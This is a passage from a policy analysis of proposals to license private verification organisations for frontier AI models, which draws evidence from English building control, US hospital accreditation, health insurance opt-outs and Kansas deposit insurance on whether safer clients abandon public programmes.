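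The bill does not create a government test before release, and it gives developers no protection from lawsuits in return for using an IVO. A bad report wouldn't stop a release. The developer would have to tell the government how it planned to respond to the IVO's recommendations, but would face no penalty under the bill for declining to follow them. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model and where Ball was a fellow, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

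Federal testing of AI models would remain voluntary under the bill, so a developer with an IVO could still stop submitting models to the public tester.

The rules for revoking an IVO's licence resemble the vigilant incentive. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This exception makes it safer for an honest IVO to accept a risky client. It also encourages IVOs to protect themselves by issuing long lists of warnings, and officials would have to work out which ones mattered. IVOs could refuse any developer.

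The bill would make IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that resulted from wilful misconduct. Clark and Hadfield say a similar immunity helped credit rating agencies escape accountability before 2008. Those agencies also had almost no government oversight, whereas the bill would provide it for IVOs. The main threat to a careless IVO would be losing its licence, so deterring carelessness would depend largely on whether officials could recognise bad work.

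### Developers below the threshold

The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on computing, spending and revenue, which are only rough guides to risk. A company could spend $20bn on AI over three years and need only the yearly audit if its revenue was $4bn. If it had almost no revenue because it hadn't released a product, it would need no outside check. Developers could not get under the limits by splitting into subsidiaries, because the bill counts affiliated companies together, and no company is likely to turn down billions in revenue to avoid an assessment. The greater danger is that a small company will build a dangerous model, rather than that a large one will evade the limits.

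This gap could widen. Ball estimates that AI algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year, so a developer could match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today with only a fifth as many next year. That developer might then not count as a frontier developer. The leading companies would remain covered because they keep using more computing, but companies a year or two behind them could reach today's dangerous abilities without anyone checking. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

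### State designs

California's failed bill, SB 813, was close to Ball's plan. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in court. California had no state test for the certificate to replace, so the bill could not have drawn developers away from one. It might still have given them a reason to neglect voluntary federal tests, which offered no such protection.

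Connecticut has a pilot for up to five IVOs. Because there are so few frontier developers, the pilot is more useful for testing whether IVOs can do the work than for seeing how they compete. Virginia chose a study, which on its own neither requires developers to get certified nor rewards them for it.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office names recent safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. Connecticut could probably keep a voluntary pilot under the Act, but it could not require developers to use an IVO.

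### Who checks the certifiers

Hadfield and Clark partly accept Weil's objection that officials need their own expertise to supervise certifiers. They say government would still have to recruit technical experts and pay for strong oversight, but they expect this to cost less than if government did all the regulation itself.

Judging certifiers by outcomes is hardest for rare disasters. A government can count car crashes and compare one certifier's clients with another's. It can also set numerical targets for some kinds of AI behaviour. A Chinese standard that Hadfield and Clark describe requires models to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of permitted ones. But if no certified model has helped anyone make a biological weapon, that could be because the certifiers are good or because nobody has tried. Officials can't wait for the outcome, so they have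 to judge the certifiers' tests, which in practice requires staff who can run such tests themselves.

The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of delegating certification with weak supervision. Before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had let manufacturers' own staff do much of its certification work. Clark and Hadfield cite a government investigation that found one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 of these staff and had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. They point out that Boeing, unlike an independent certifier, was checking its own work. But a regulator that checks so little would probably miss an independent certifier's mistakes too.

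Clark and Hadfield find a more encouraging example in medical devices. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by an approved private organisation as proof that a manufacturer meets their quality rules. Officials watch some of the audits. Between January 2017 and August 2018, participation grew from 222 manufacturers to 2,711. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to tell how well the programme worked, and popularity with manufacturers isn't evidence of strictness. But the programme does show that governments can supervise private auditors directly without doing every audit.

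Supporters of licensing could reply that certifiers can check one another. Hadfield and Clark expect competitors to expose cheats, and under the FRONTIER Act the government could have one IVO repeat another's work. These checks would catch some errors, but IVOs that all depend on the same few developers for business may be reluctant to embarrass one another's clients. They may also all miss the same problems, which only a retest by someone other than an IVO would reveal.

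### Too few developers for a market

Hadfield and Clark argue for supervising certifiers instead of developers partly because there would be fewer of them. They imagine a government overseeing five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. But only about five American developers are at the frontier. If the government licensed five certifiers, it would supervise about as many organisations as if it assessed those developers directly, with an extra layer between it and the models.

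Hadfield and Clark warn that competition among regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and has to be at risk of losing some. A certifier could find more clients by getting licences in several countries, but few companies anywhere develop the most advanced models.

A government assessor could start sooner, because CAISI already tests models from the main American developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one got its licence. A government assessor also doesn't depend on developers for its income.

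Advocates of private certification can answer that a public assessor may face political pressure of its own, such as the White House's request for informal reports from the Commerce Department's testers, and can lose its budget after an election. Hadfield and Clark add that public employees lack the incentives to invent new ways of testing. In their first paper, they argue that companies may share data more freely with a private body under contract than with a government that might misuse it.

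These are good reasons to have private certifiers alongside a public assessor, but weaker reasons to have no public assessor at all. If a government needs skilled testers to supervise five certifiers, it has already paid for much of what it would need to test five developers' models itself. The case for licensing is much stronger further from the frontier, where thousands of companies build products on these models and no public tester could examine them all.

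## Do safer clients leave? Evidence from building and hospital inspection

English builders and American hospitals can replace a public inspection with a private one. If the first view is right, the clients that are safest or cheapest to inspect should leave the public inspectors first, whereas the second view implies that risky clients will leave. A fair test would compare clients when they choose an inspector, because public inspectors can run into problems later for other reasons, such as budget cuts.

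### England lets builders choose

Most building work in England needs approval from building control, a service that checks plans and visits sites to see whether the work meets national rules on matters such as structure, fire safety and drainage. The Building Act 1984 let private firms compete with local councils to provide this service but left councils responsible for enforcement. A firm that takes on a project sends the council an "initial notice" and then does most of what the council would have done.

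The first private inspector was the National House Building Council (NHBC), which also sells warranties on new homes. It was approved in 1986 according to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), a government-appointed review group, or in 1985 according to the trade journalist Gerrard. NHBC had no private rivals until a register for other firms opened in 1997. Many developers then chose private inspectors for speed and commercial flexibility.

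In 2012 and 2013, the government removed several of the stages at which builders had to notify the council for an inspection. The number of visits became largely a matter of judgement. The panel thinks this helped clients buy a service with fewer or less intrusive inspections than their projects needed.

In 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London housing block with combustible cladding, killed 72 people. Judith Hackitt, an engineer who reviewed building safety for the government, recommended in 2018 that private inspectors should no longer approve high-rise homes. The Building Safety Act 2022 stopped developers of higher-risk buildings from choosing their inspector and gave the work to a new national body, the Building Safety Regulator. These buildings are hospitals, care homes or blocks with two or more homes, and are at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. Developers of other buildings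 can still choose their inspector.

The Grenfell inquiry later asked whether anyone with a commercial interest should do building control, and whether a single national authority should do all of it. The government set up the panel, chaired by Hackitt, to answer these questions. The panel's May 2026 report concluded that nobody designing the system from scratch would let builders choose their own regulator, and recommended ending that choice.

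### Unequal duties

Councils have to accept every project that comes to them, but private firms can choose which to take. *Building Safety Regulator Underpinning Insight* (2022) describes interviews, mostly with building inspectors, that a research company conducted for HSE, Britain's health and safety regulator. Private firms decided what work to take, how many people to employ and what to pay them. Council managers had limited control over their budgets, and council teams were more likely to be generalists. Private firms could therefore have cream-skimmed, but this doesn't prove that they did.

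Only councils can order a builder to correct a breach or stop work. A private firm that wants formal action has to hand the project to the council and lose the client. The panel heard that some firms delay this to protect their relationship with the client. Enforcement is also expensive, and councils can't charge for much of it. The panel's earlier problem statement, Building Control Independent Panel (2025), lists advice, investigations and enforcement among the duties that bring in no fees.

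Councils also process their competitors' paperwork for free. The government's *Assessment of impacts* estimates that they receive about 180,000 initial notices a year, each of which takes around 15 minutes to process. A final certificate takes about 25 minutes. The central estimate of the cost is roughly £100m over ten years, which averages only about £40,000 a year per council, perhaps enough for one junior post. This estimate is very uncertain and leaves out the cost of enforcing the rules against bad builders.

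Regulations from 2010 restrict the costs that councils can recover through fees, while private firms can charge what they like. Even if councils could raise their fees, they might lose customers to private firms that have fewer unpaid duties. *Assessment of impacts* describes this as a cap set by the market. Either taxpayers cover the shortfall or the council provides a worse service.

Very few councils publish accounts for building control. Most of those that do have a sizeable and growing deficit, according to *Building control* (2025), a consultation paper from the housing ministry (MHCLG). Private competition isn't the only cause. The panel heard that councils often put their building control fees into their general budgets, so a department that won more customers would not necessarily have more money for inspectors.

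This is closer to the fixed-cost problem described earlier than to adverse selection, because a council must be able to deal with dangerous buildings and bad builders no matter how many paying projects it has.

Warranties may give private firms another advantage. Some witnesses told the panel that firms could sell building control cheaply because they made their money on the accompanying warranty. Others saw the combination as a safeguard, since a company that has to pay for defects has reason to find them early. This argument resembles Weil's case for making AI assessors pay for their mistakes. The panel had no objection in principle to firms selling building control and warranties together, provided the inspections stayed independent and the charges were clear.

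Private firms also pay better. Councils sometimes lose newly trained inspectors after a few years, before public-sector pensions and job security matter much to them. The panel reports that England is already about 2,000 inspectors short, and that another 1,500 are likely to retire by 2035. Higher private pay can explain why the shortage is worse for councils, but not why so few people enter the profession.

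### Unfinished projects come back

English councils are providers of last resort, meaning public bodies that must take the cases nobody else accepts or finishes. An unfinished project's return from a private firm to the council is called a reversion. The firm may have gone out of business, lost its registration, or found a breach that the builder would not fix. After the firm cancels its notice, the client generally has seven days to find another private inspector. If the client doesn't find one, the council must take over, according to Bradford Council's guidance for builders, *Cancellation of initial notices and reversions*.

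Cancellations are uncommon. *Assessment of impacts* puts them at about 1.5% of initial notices, or 2,800 a year, and some of those projects change to another private firm or never start. But many can arrive at once. A court wound up the Assent group, which included two private inspection firms, in November 2025, according to the official notice to clients, *Assent Building Control Compliance Limited* (2025). One council received 300 cancellation notices and introduced special fees for reversions, according to Open Council Network's *Revision of Building Control Fees & Charges to accommodate* (2025). Kirklees Council's *Statement about Assent Building Control Ltd* records that Assent cancelled more than 180 projects in another area.

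Councils find it harder to take over inspecting a half-built house than to inspect it from the start, because concrete already covers the foundations and plasterboard may hide the fire barriers. The panel found some evidence that private firms charge too little for projects and inspect them too rarely, knowing that councils will have to take over those that go wrong. It thought this weakened the firms' finances over time and led to closures such as Assent's. When a firm closes, the council has to do the inspection work that the low fee did not cover.

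Reversions can make a council's projects riskier than a private firm's even if builders choose between them at random. Suppose there are 1,000 projects, of which 5% have serious faults. The council and the private firms each start with 500 projects, including 25 faulty ones. The private firms then drop 15 of their faulty projects, which revert to the council. The council now has 515 projects, of which 40, or nearly 8%, are faulty. The private firms have 485, of which 10, or about 2%, are faulty. Anyone who saw only the final figures would wrongly conclude that risky builders prefer the council.

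A firm that drops a difficult client sends a bad project back to the council, but a firm that goes bankrupt sends back good and bad projects together. Assent's collapse therefore provides a lot of evidence about how well councils cope with sudden extra work and very little about adverse selection.

Private AI certifiers could drop difficult cases late in the same way. If a certifier could drop a model after months without a clear result, the public tester would receive the models that were hard to assess, with an incomplete record of what the certifier had tried, and would probably have to repeat much of the work.

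### Who had the riskier projects at the start?

There is good evidence that England's public provider of last resort is weak, but not that riskier projects went to councils from the beginning. The panel doesn't break down public and private projects by risk. It warns that national data don't reliably record inspections, signs of risk, results or enforcement, so the regulator could not easily produce such a breakdown.

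The interviews for HSE suggest the opposite of what the first view predicts for the most complex projects. Large private firms often specialised in high-rise buildings and worked all over the country, while suburban and rural councils mostly inspected ordinary homes and had few complicated projects. But high-rise work also took up a large share of some city councils' time, and some small private firms deliberately stuck to houses. The interviews covered too few organisations to show how common each pattern was.

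The two sides disagreed about this long before the panel was set up. In *Building control should come together and back reform* (2019), LABC, which represents council inspectors, rejected the claim that private firms handled far more of the complex projects, and complained that its rivals had offered no evidence. It put the councils' share at more than 65% of building control work in England and Wales. LABC had an interest in a high figure, but if the figure is roughly right, the public pool had shrunk but not unravelled more than 30 years after private inspection began.

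Simple building work can be risky too, because a careless builder can make even a small extension dangerous. Carelessness is also a better reason than complexity to seek a lenient inspector. The panel's problem statement says that clients in a hurry would often choose the lowest quote and the quickest route to approval. This fits the second view, in which riskier clients go private. But low prices and fast service also appeal to careful builders, and nobody has measured how careful and careless builders divided between public and private inspectors.

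The council inspected Grenfell Tower's refurbishment. The inquiry, as MHCLG quotes it, found that the council's building control department had not properly checked the design or the choice of materials. Its surveyor was overworked and inadequately trained, and did not understand the danger of the cladding. The council had cut its staff drastically. Inspectors around the country had also missed unsuitable cladding on many other buildings.

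Competition may have contributed to these failures. The inquiry found that councils competing for business faced a conflict of interest similar to that of private firms. But the panel also blames two problems that don't depend on private competition: years of neglect of the public service, and the conflict of interest when a council has to inspect its own building projects. The panel describes private firms as expanding to fill gaps in public capacity, so some clients may have left because the public service was already in decline.

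Private inspectors cited Grenfell in their defence. Building's *Private approved inspectors ‘insulted’ by Hackitt report* quotes Paul Wilkins, chair of their trade association, objecting to the suggestion that they would pass bad work to win the next job. Wilkins planned to write to Hackitt asking for the evidence. Geoff Wilkinson, who ran a private inspection firm, told Gerrard that whether an inspector was public or private was irrelevant, since both were paid for their work. He wanted one licensing authority for all inspectors, and NHBC wanted a single regulator and a common code of conduct.

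Hackitt later accepted part of this argument. In the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Hackitt told peers that both councils and private firms had examples of good and bad practice. She said some people in private firms were overseeing a very large number of new buildings at once, but that both councils and firms were short of staff.

The panel objects to letting clients choose their inspector because of the pressure this puts on both council and private inspectors. Either can lose a client by being too strict, a council inspector to a private firm and a private inspector to the council or another firm. The private inspectors were right that nobody had shown their work to be generally worse than the councils', but that doesn't answer the panel's objection.

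### Taking the choice away

The panel wants to replace the councils' building control departments, about 250 to 300 by its count, with fewer, larger public bodies independent of councils. Each would receive all the projects in its area and assign them to inspectors according to skill, capacity and risk. Under the panel's preferred option, private firms and council-owned services would continue to do the inspections. The new bodies would issue completion certificates, enforce the rules and act as the provider of last resort.

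Clients could still express a preference during the transition, but the public body would make the final decision. Fixed fees would stop inspectors from undercutting one another. The new bodies would have to spend their income on building control. Independent assignment was also part of the successful reform of pollution audits in Gujarat, and a government could use it for AI certifiers.

Some of the proposals could start sooner. The panel asks the government to consider compulsory inspections at important stages of common projects, such as when a builder lays foundations. Private firms would gain the power to order a builder to fix or stop work, so they could act without giving up the project. Councils would get fees that cover the full cost of their duties, including enforcement.

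Independent assignment would prevent builders from looking for a lenient inspector and private firms from taking only the easy work, as long as the firms could not refuse the projects assigned to them. If they could refuse projects or abandon them halfway, hard cases would still end up with the public body, and its fees would have to cover more than the cost of an average inspection.

The government has accepted the panel's principles but has not committed to the details. A new national regulator for construction is not expected before 2028, according to Mondaq's *Government Responds To Single Construction Regulator Consultation* (2026). In UK Parliament's *Sewers* (2026), a written answer about drainage from October 2026, a minister said the full response to the panel was still to come and that the government had made £55m available for the building control workforce.

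### Most American hospitals go private

American hospitals have moved much further towards private inspection. To receive payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. State inspectors can check this on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor approved by CMS to do so. Accreditation is voluntary, as CMS's *FY 2021 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2023) explains, but it excuses the hospital from the routine state inspection, which makes it a replacing certificate in the terms used for AI.

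In the 2015 fiscal year, 89% of US hospitals, or about 3,500, used a private accreditor. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, a nonprofit. In Britain, councils kept most building inspection work, according to figures from Local Authority Building Control (LABC).

In the medical journal *BMJ*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected by the state. The state-inspected hospitals tended to be smaller, were more often rural and did less teaching. They may have fewer resources, but they are probably quicker to inspect than a large teaching hospital with dozens of specialised departments.

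Money may explain much of this sorting. Accreditors charge fees, so a small hospital has a good reason to accept a publicly funded inspection instead. A large hospital can easily afford the fee and may value the accreditor's reputation. The public inspectors then keep small clients, whereas in the example of the ten AI developers, the clients that were cheapest to test left first.

### Are patients safer in accredited hospitals?

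Lam and colleagues used Medicare records for more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over who entered hospital in 2014 with one of 15 common medical conditions or for one of six common types of surgery. They counted deaths and readmissions within 30 days, adjusting for differences between patients, and compared patients' ratings of their care.

| Result | Privately accredited | State-inspected |
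|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the study's strict standard for statistical significance, and they were in opposite directions. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had no clear advantage over those accredited by other private organizations.

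Patients in the hospitals that stayed with state inspectors did not do noticeably worse, as they should have if safer hospitals had left in large numbers. This counts against strong adverse selection. But the study can't separate a hospital's quality before it chose an inspector from the inspector's effect. If better hospitals chose private accreditors and those accreditors then missed more problems, the two effects could partly cancel out. Deaths and readmissions also reflect only some of the problems inspectors look for, and would not reflect a blocked fire exit, for example, unless there was a fire.

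An earlier comparison found a larger gap. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) followed hospitals between 2004 and 2008, measuring whether they gave recommended treatments for common diseases. Hospitals with Joint Commission accreditation started ahead and improved more. Their early lead fits the first view, but accreditation could also have caused it, since many of the hospitals had been accredited for years. Most of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission, and a hospital can improve on these measures without saving noticeably more lives.

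Studies from other countries reveal no more about who chooses private inspection. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a literature review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits from accreditation, five found none, and no study found it harmful overall. Several of the favourable studies compared hospitals that met an accreditor's standards well with hospitals that met them badly. These studies suggest that the standards are useful, but can't show whether a state inspector would have applied them as well as a private one.

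### Checking the accreditors' work

Hospital inspection has had a safeguard that English building control lacks. State inspectors carried out their own full inspections of a sample of accredited hospitals, normally within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. CMS calculated a "disparity rate", the share of these repeat inspections in which the state found a serious problem that the accreditor had missed.

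*CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, looked at 500 repeat inspections of hospitals with Joint Commission accreditation. State inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 of the hospitals. The Joint Commission had missed them in 123, which is 78% of the deficient hospitals and about a quarter of the whole sample.

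NCHR, an American health research group that campaigns for stricter rules, cites more recent CMS disparity rates of 46% for hospitals and 57% for psychiatric hospitals. According to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*, the missed problems often concerned buildings, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights.

These repeat inspections are strong evidence that an accreditor's approval does not guarantee compliance, but the rates don't show that private accreditors are wrong half the time and state inspectors are right. A fault can appear in the weeks between the two visits, and two teams may judge the same ward differently. To find out whether state inspectors are more thorough, CMS would need to send a second state team to hospitals that the first had just inspected and calculate the same rate.

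CMS (2026) also reports more direct reasons to doubt the accreditors' independence. Some sold advice to hospitals and other providers shortly before inspecting them, and some told providers when inspectors would visit. Some providers also kept their accreditation after the government had expelled them for poor care from Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. This last problem should be easy to prevent, since noticing an expulsion requires no medical judgement.

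Under a rule issued in June 2026, state staff will gradually stop repeating inspections and instead watch the accreditors at work. The AHA, the hospitals' trade association, presents the change as reducing the burden on providers. CMS had tried this approach in 30 inspections in fiscal year 2019 and resumed the experiment in 2024, according to its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025).

Watching inspectors work can show whether they ask the right questions and look in the right places, and it spares the hospital a second inspection. But inspectors who know they are being watched have reason to be more careful than usual. A repeat visit reveals what they missed on an ordinary day. Gujarat's reform used unannounced repeat measurements for the same reason. An AI tester that only watched private certifiers at work would also miss this information.

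### Two sets of safeguards

The English and American systems differ in how they pay public inspectors, check private ones and deal with failures.

| | English building control | US hospital inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Public inspectors' money | Fees that the law limits, plus council budgets | Annual federal funding |
| Check on private inspectors | Registration and performance data | Approval by CMS and repeat inspections, with observation now replacing the repeats |
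| Punishment for failing clients | Council can order repairs, stop work or prosecute | CMS can exclude the hospital from Medicare |
| After private inspection fails | Council must take over unfinished projects | State inspectors monitor corrections at hospitals where they found serious faults |
| Cases with no choice | Higher-risk buildings | Expelled hospitals trying to return |

American state inspectors do not compete with accreditors for hospitals' fees. When a hospital leaves, the inspectors lose some routine work, but their income isn't directly cut. They can also be strict without losing a paying customer. An English council that loses a building project also loses the fee, and may have to take the project back later in worse condition.

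The new American rule also sends some of the worst cases back to public inspectors. After the government expels a provider, its accreditor has five business days to withdraw accreditation, and state inspectors must oversee the provider for a period before it can return, according to MLO's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz*. Reversions in England have a similar effect, but the American rule does this deliberately. It also uses the expulsion to identify the hard cases, so the public inspector doesn't depend on a private firm to admit that it is in difficulty.

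Secure fee income alone would not solve the public inspectors' problems, and federal funding hasn't either. CMS's *Spotlight* (2026) reports that the annual inspection budget has stayed flat since fiscal year 2015 while complaint investigations have increased. In autumn 2025, CMS began studying whether private accreditors could help with providers that still rely on state inspection. It is comparing the accreditors' findings with the states' and sending federal inspectors to accompany them. If CMS uses accreditors more widely, state inspectors will lose more of their routine work because the government could not afford it, whether or not the providers wanted to leave.

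## Do public programmes survive losing their safer members?

Nobody recorded how risky English building projects were when builders chose an inspector, so we can't tell from the councils' experience whether safer clients left first. Insurers keep better records because they pay for each member's losses. Researchers have used such records to find out who left several shared programmes and what happened to those programmes afterwards.

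### Harvard's generous health plan

In 1994, Harvard University offered its staff a generous health plan with a wide choice of doctors, as well as several cheaper plans that restricted the choice. About 20% took the generous plan. For a single person, it cost about $800 a year more than an average cheaper plan, but Harvard paid most of the difference, leaving the employee to pay about $280. In 1995, with its benefits budget in deficit, Harvard began contributing the same amount whichever plan an employee chose. A single employee on a mid-range salary now paid $1,152 a year for the generous plan, up from $555.

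Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, could separate the effect of the new prices from other changes because two unions, with about 3,000 of the 10,000 full-time staff, did not accept the new prices until 1996. Enrolment in the generous plan fell by four percentage points in 1995 among employees who faced the new prices that year. It barely changed among the rest until 1996, when their prices rose too.

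The plan lost money in 1995, so the insurer raised the premium by about 16% after inflation. A family then paid about $2,000 a year more for it than for a cheaper plan, up from $500 in 1994. Of the plan's members, 39% switched to a cheaper one. Their medical spending in 1995 had been 20% below the plan's average, while spending by those who stayed had been 11% above it. Enrolment fell to 8% of staff, the plan lost money again, and Harvard and the insurer agreed to close it, all in three years.

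This was an employer's plan, and no government had a duty to keep it open. It still shows the mechanism in the example of the ten AI developers, because the price depended on what the remaining members cost and each round of exits raised it. The people who left were four or five years younger on average than those who stayed. Harvard knew everyone's age but charged young and old the same, so the sorting didn't depend on hidden information.

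The damage was limited. Three of the cheaper plans added an option to see outside doctors, which 7% of members chose in 1997. Cutler and Reber estimate that adverse selection cost the equivalent of 2% to 4% of health spending, while tougher bargaining and more competition cut Harvard's premiums by 5% to 8%, mostly at the expense of insurers' profits. Harvard therefore came out ahead even though the reform destroyed its best plan, so it had little financial reason to reverse the reform.

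### Medicare and its private rivals

Americans in Medicare can stay in the traditional programme, in which the government pays their doctors and hospitals directly, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays a private plan a fixed amount for each member. Plans must accept anyone in their area who applies, but they decide where to advertise and which extras to offer, such as gym membership.

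Before 2004, the payment depended mainly on a member's age, sex and county, and hardly at all on health. The formula explained only about 1% of the variation in people's medical costs. Studies from that period found that people who switched to private plans cost 20% to 37% less than similar people who stayed. The government then introduced risk adjustment, paying plans more for members likely to cost more. It gave each person a risk score based on about 70 medical conditions, and finished phasing in the scores by 2007.

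*How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, by Brown, Duggan and colleagues, used survey data to compare people who joined private plans with people who stayed in traditional Medicare, before and after the change. People who joined after 2004 had higher risk scores than earlier joiners, as officials had hoped, but they also cost less relative to their scores. Private plans had stopped avoiding people with a diagnosis and were attracting those whose diagnosis made them look costlier than they were.

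A worked example in the study has three equally common kinds of people. A healthy person costs 5 units a year, someone whose cancer is in remission costs 6, and someone on chemotherapy costs 13. Without risk adjustment, the government pays a private plan the overall average of 8 for each member. If the plan spends 1 unit to recruit each healthy person, it makes a profit of 2 on each. With risk adjustment, the government pays 5 for a healthy person and 9.5, the average of 6 and 13, for anyone with cancer. Recruiting healthy people now loses money, but if the plan can find patients in remission at a cost of 2 each, it makes 1.5 on each. The government's overpayment for each person recruited rises from 3 units to 3.5.

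Something similar happened in practice, because sick people's costs vary far more than healthy people's. Before the reform, Hispanic members cost about $1,200 less on average than the payment for them. After it, Hispanic members with a history of heart failure cost about $3,500 less than the payment for them. Brown and colleagues found no evidence that overpayments fell, and their estimates suggest a rise equal to about 9% of average Medicare spending per person.

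Traditional Medicare has nevertheless survived. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that 55% of eligible people were in private plans in 2025, up from 37% in 2018. It estimates that the government will spend 14% more, or $76bn, on people in these plans in 2026 than if they were in traditional Medicare. It attributes $57bn to members who cost less than their risk scores predict, even before a plan does anything to manage their care, and $22bn to plans recording more diagnoses, which raises the scores. Without these two effects, private plans would cost the government about $3bn less than traditional Medicare.

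Both the size of the overpayment and its causes are open to dispute. A year earlier, MedPAC had projected a gap of 20% for 2025, and it attributes the drop mainly to an improved risk formula. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for a group that supports the private plans, cites a government analysis that puts the difference in recorded diagnoses at 1.5% to 2%, much less than the commission's figure. But even if the recording of diagnoses added nothing, the commission's estimate would still be $54bn, nearly all of it from selection.

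Traditional Medicare avoided a spiral like Harvard's because it doesn't have to cover its members' costs from their premiums. Taxes cover much of the cost, and people in private plans contribute too. When selection raises the total, everyone pays more. MedPAC calculates that payments to private plans will add $11bn to premiums in 2026, or about $175 per person. People who stay in traditional Medicare pay this increase too, so they help fund private plans whose extra benefits they don't get.

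Public money may keep insurance available without keeping many insurers in business. Kong, Layton and Shepard (2023), in *Adverse Selection and (un)Natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets*, show that insurers competing for healthy, price-conscious customers can cut prices so far that few insurers survive, or in the extreme case only one, even where subsidies or a legal duty to buy insurance keep the market going.

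### Germany's opt-out

Most people in Germany must belong to the public health insurance scheme, but high earners, public officials and some self-employed people may buy private insurance instead. Contributions to the public scheme rise with income and don't depend on health. Someone who switches to private insurance stops contributing, and so leaves the public scheme more completely than under the American arrangement.

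Panthöfer (2015), in *Risk selection under public health insurance with opt-out*, shows that healthy people may stay in a public scheme even when they can leave. If private insurers know how healthy each applicant is, they offer healthy people a low price and the public scheme keeps the sick. If they don't know, they may offer a cheap policy with limited cover to attract the healthy, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model. Some healthy people will then prefer the public scheme's fuller cover, and the public pool could be healthier than average.

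To find out which applies, Panthöfer compared the hospital stays of publicly and privately insured people in a long-running household survey. In Germany, the type of insurance doesn't appear to affect whether someone goes into hospital, so any difference in stays should reflect who chose which insurance. The public scheme was heavily adversely selected. People who rated their own health as good tended to go private. Cautious people, who were also cheaper to insure, tended to stay in the public scheme, which partly offset the loss of healthier members. A study that Panthöfer cites found the same overall pattern in Chile, which has a similar opt-out.

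German law restricts moves from private back to public insurance, but another study cited by Panthöfer found that people were more likely to make that move after their health got worse. The public scheme therefore loses their contributions while they are healthy and pays for their care when they are ill. English councils face a similar problem when they take over half-built houses.

The split also costs the public scheme money because the people who leave are richer. According to DW's *German health insurance 'cheaper without private option'* (2020), privately insured people earn 56% more on average. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Duales System kostet die Gesetzliche Krankenversicherung bis zu 145 Euro je Mitglied* (2020) reports a simulation, commissioned by the foundation, in which everyone moves into the public scheme. The scheme would gain about €9bn a year, enough to cut contributions by 0.2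 to 0.6 percentage points, or up to €145 a year per member.

Private insurers dispute that this is a real saving, since they pay doctors more than the public scheme does. In *PKV zur Bertelsmann-Studie* (2020), Florian Reuther, the director of their trade association, says the gain shrinks to €48 per member if the public scheme makes up the €6.4bn that doctors would lose on outpatient care. He puts the total extra revenue from private patients at €13.2bn, which is more than the estimated gain. So the public scheme may have a worse risk pool while the health system as a whole has more money.

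Neither side suggests that the public scheme is about to unravel. Most of its members have no right to leave, so a slightly higher contribution can't make them leave. Panthöfer notes that even among high earners, who can leave, most stay.

### Kansas banks

After the financial panic of 1907, eight American states set up schemes to repay customers of failed banks. Kansas made membership optional for banks with a state charter, because cautious bankers objected to paying for reckless ones. The premium was only slightly lower for banks with more capital to absorb losses. A bank with $100,000 of insured deposits paid $45 a year if it had $10,000 of capital, and $42.50 if it had $15,000.

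*Which Banks Choose Deposit Insurance?* (Wheelock and Kumbhakar, 1995) found that the banks most inclined to take risks were the most likely to join the deposit insurance scheme at the start. *Can Deposit Insurance Increase the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Wheelock and Wilson, 1994) collected the accounts of 259 Kansas banks. In 1910, a year after the scheme opened, members' capital averaged 18.8% of their assets, compared with 23.8% for state banks that stayed out. When crop prices collapsed after 1920 and farmers couldn't repay their loans, members failed at a rate of 4.6%, compared with 2.3% for non-members.

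Adverse selection doesn't explain all of that difference. Insurance can also make a bank more reckless because its customers no longer worry about what it does with their money, which economists call moral hazard. Wheelock and Kumbhakar detected both effects. Wheelock and Wilson found no separate effect of insurance on failure once they accounted for the banks' finances and the year, so members seem to have failed more often because their finances were weaker. It is harder to say whether they joined weak or became weak after joining.

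The fund's losses exceeded its income from 1921 onwards. Premiums reached the legal maximum in 1924, and in 1925 the state stopped paying claims. Many members still had a reason to stay, since a bank that left remained liable for its share of losses from failures during its membership and for six months after it gave notice. In 1926, the state supreme court ruled that banks could leave by giving up the bonds they had pledged as security. Membership fell from a peak of 65.6% of eligible banks in 1923 to below 10% by 1927. Customers of failed member banks never recovered 29% of their insured deposits.

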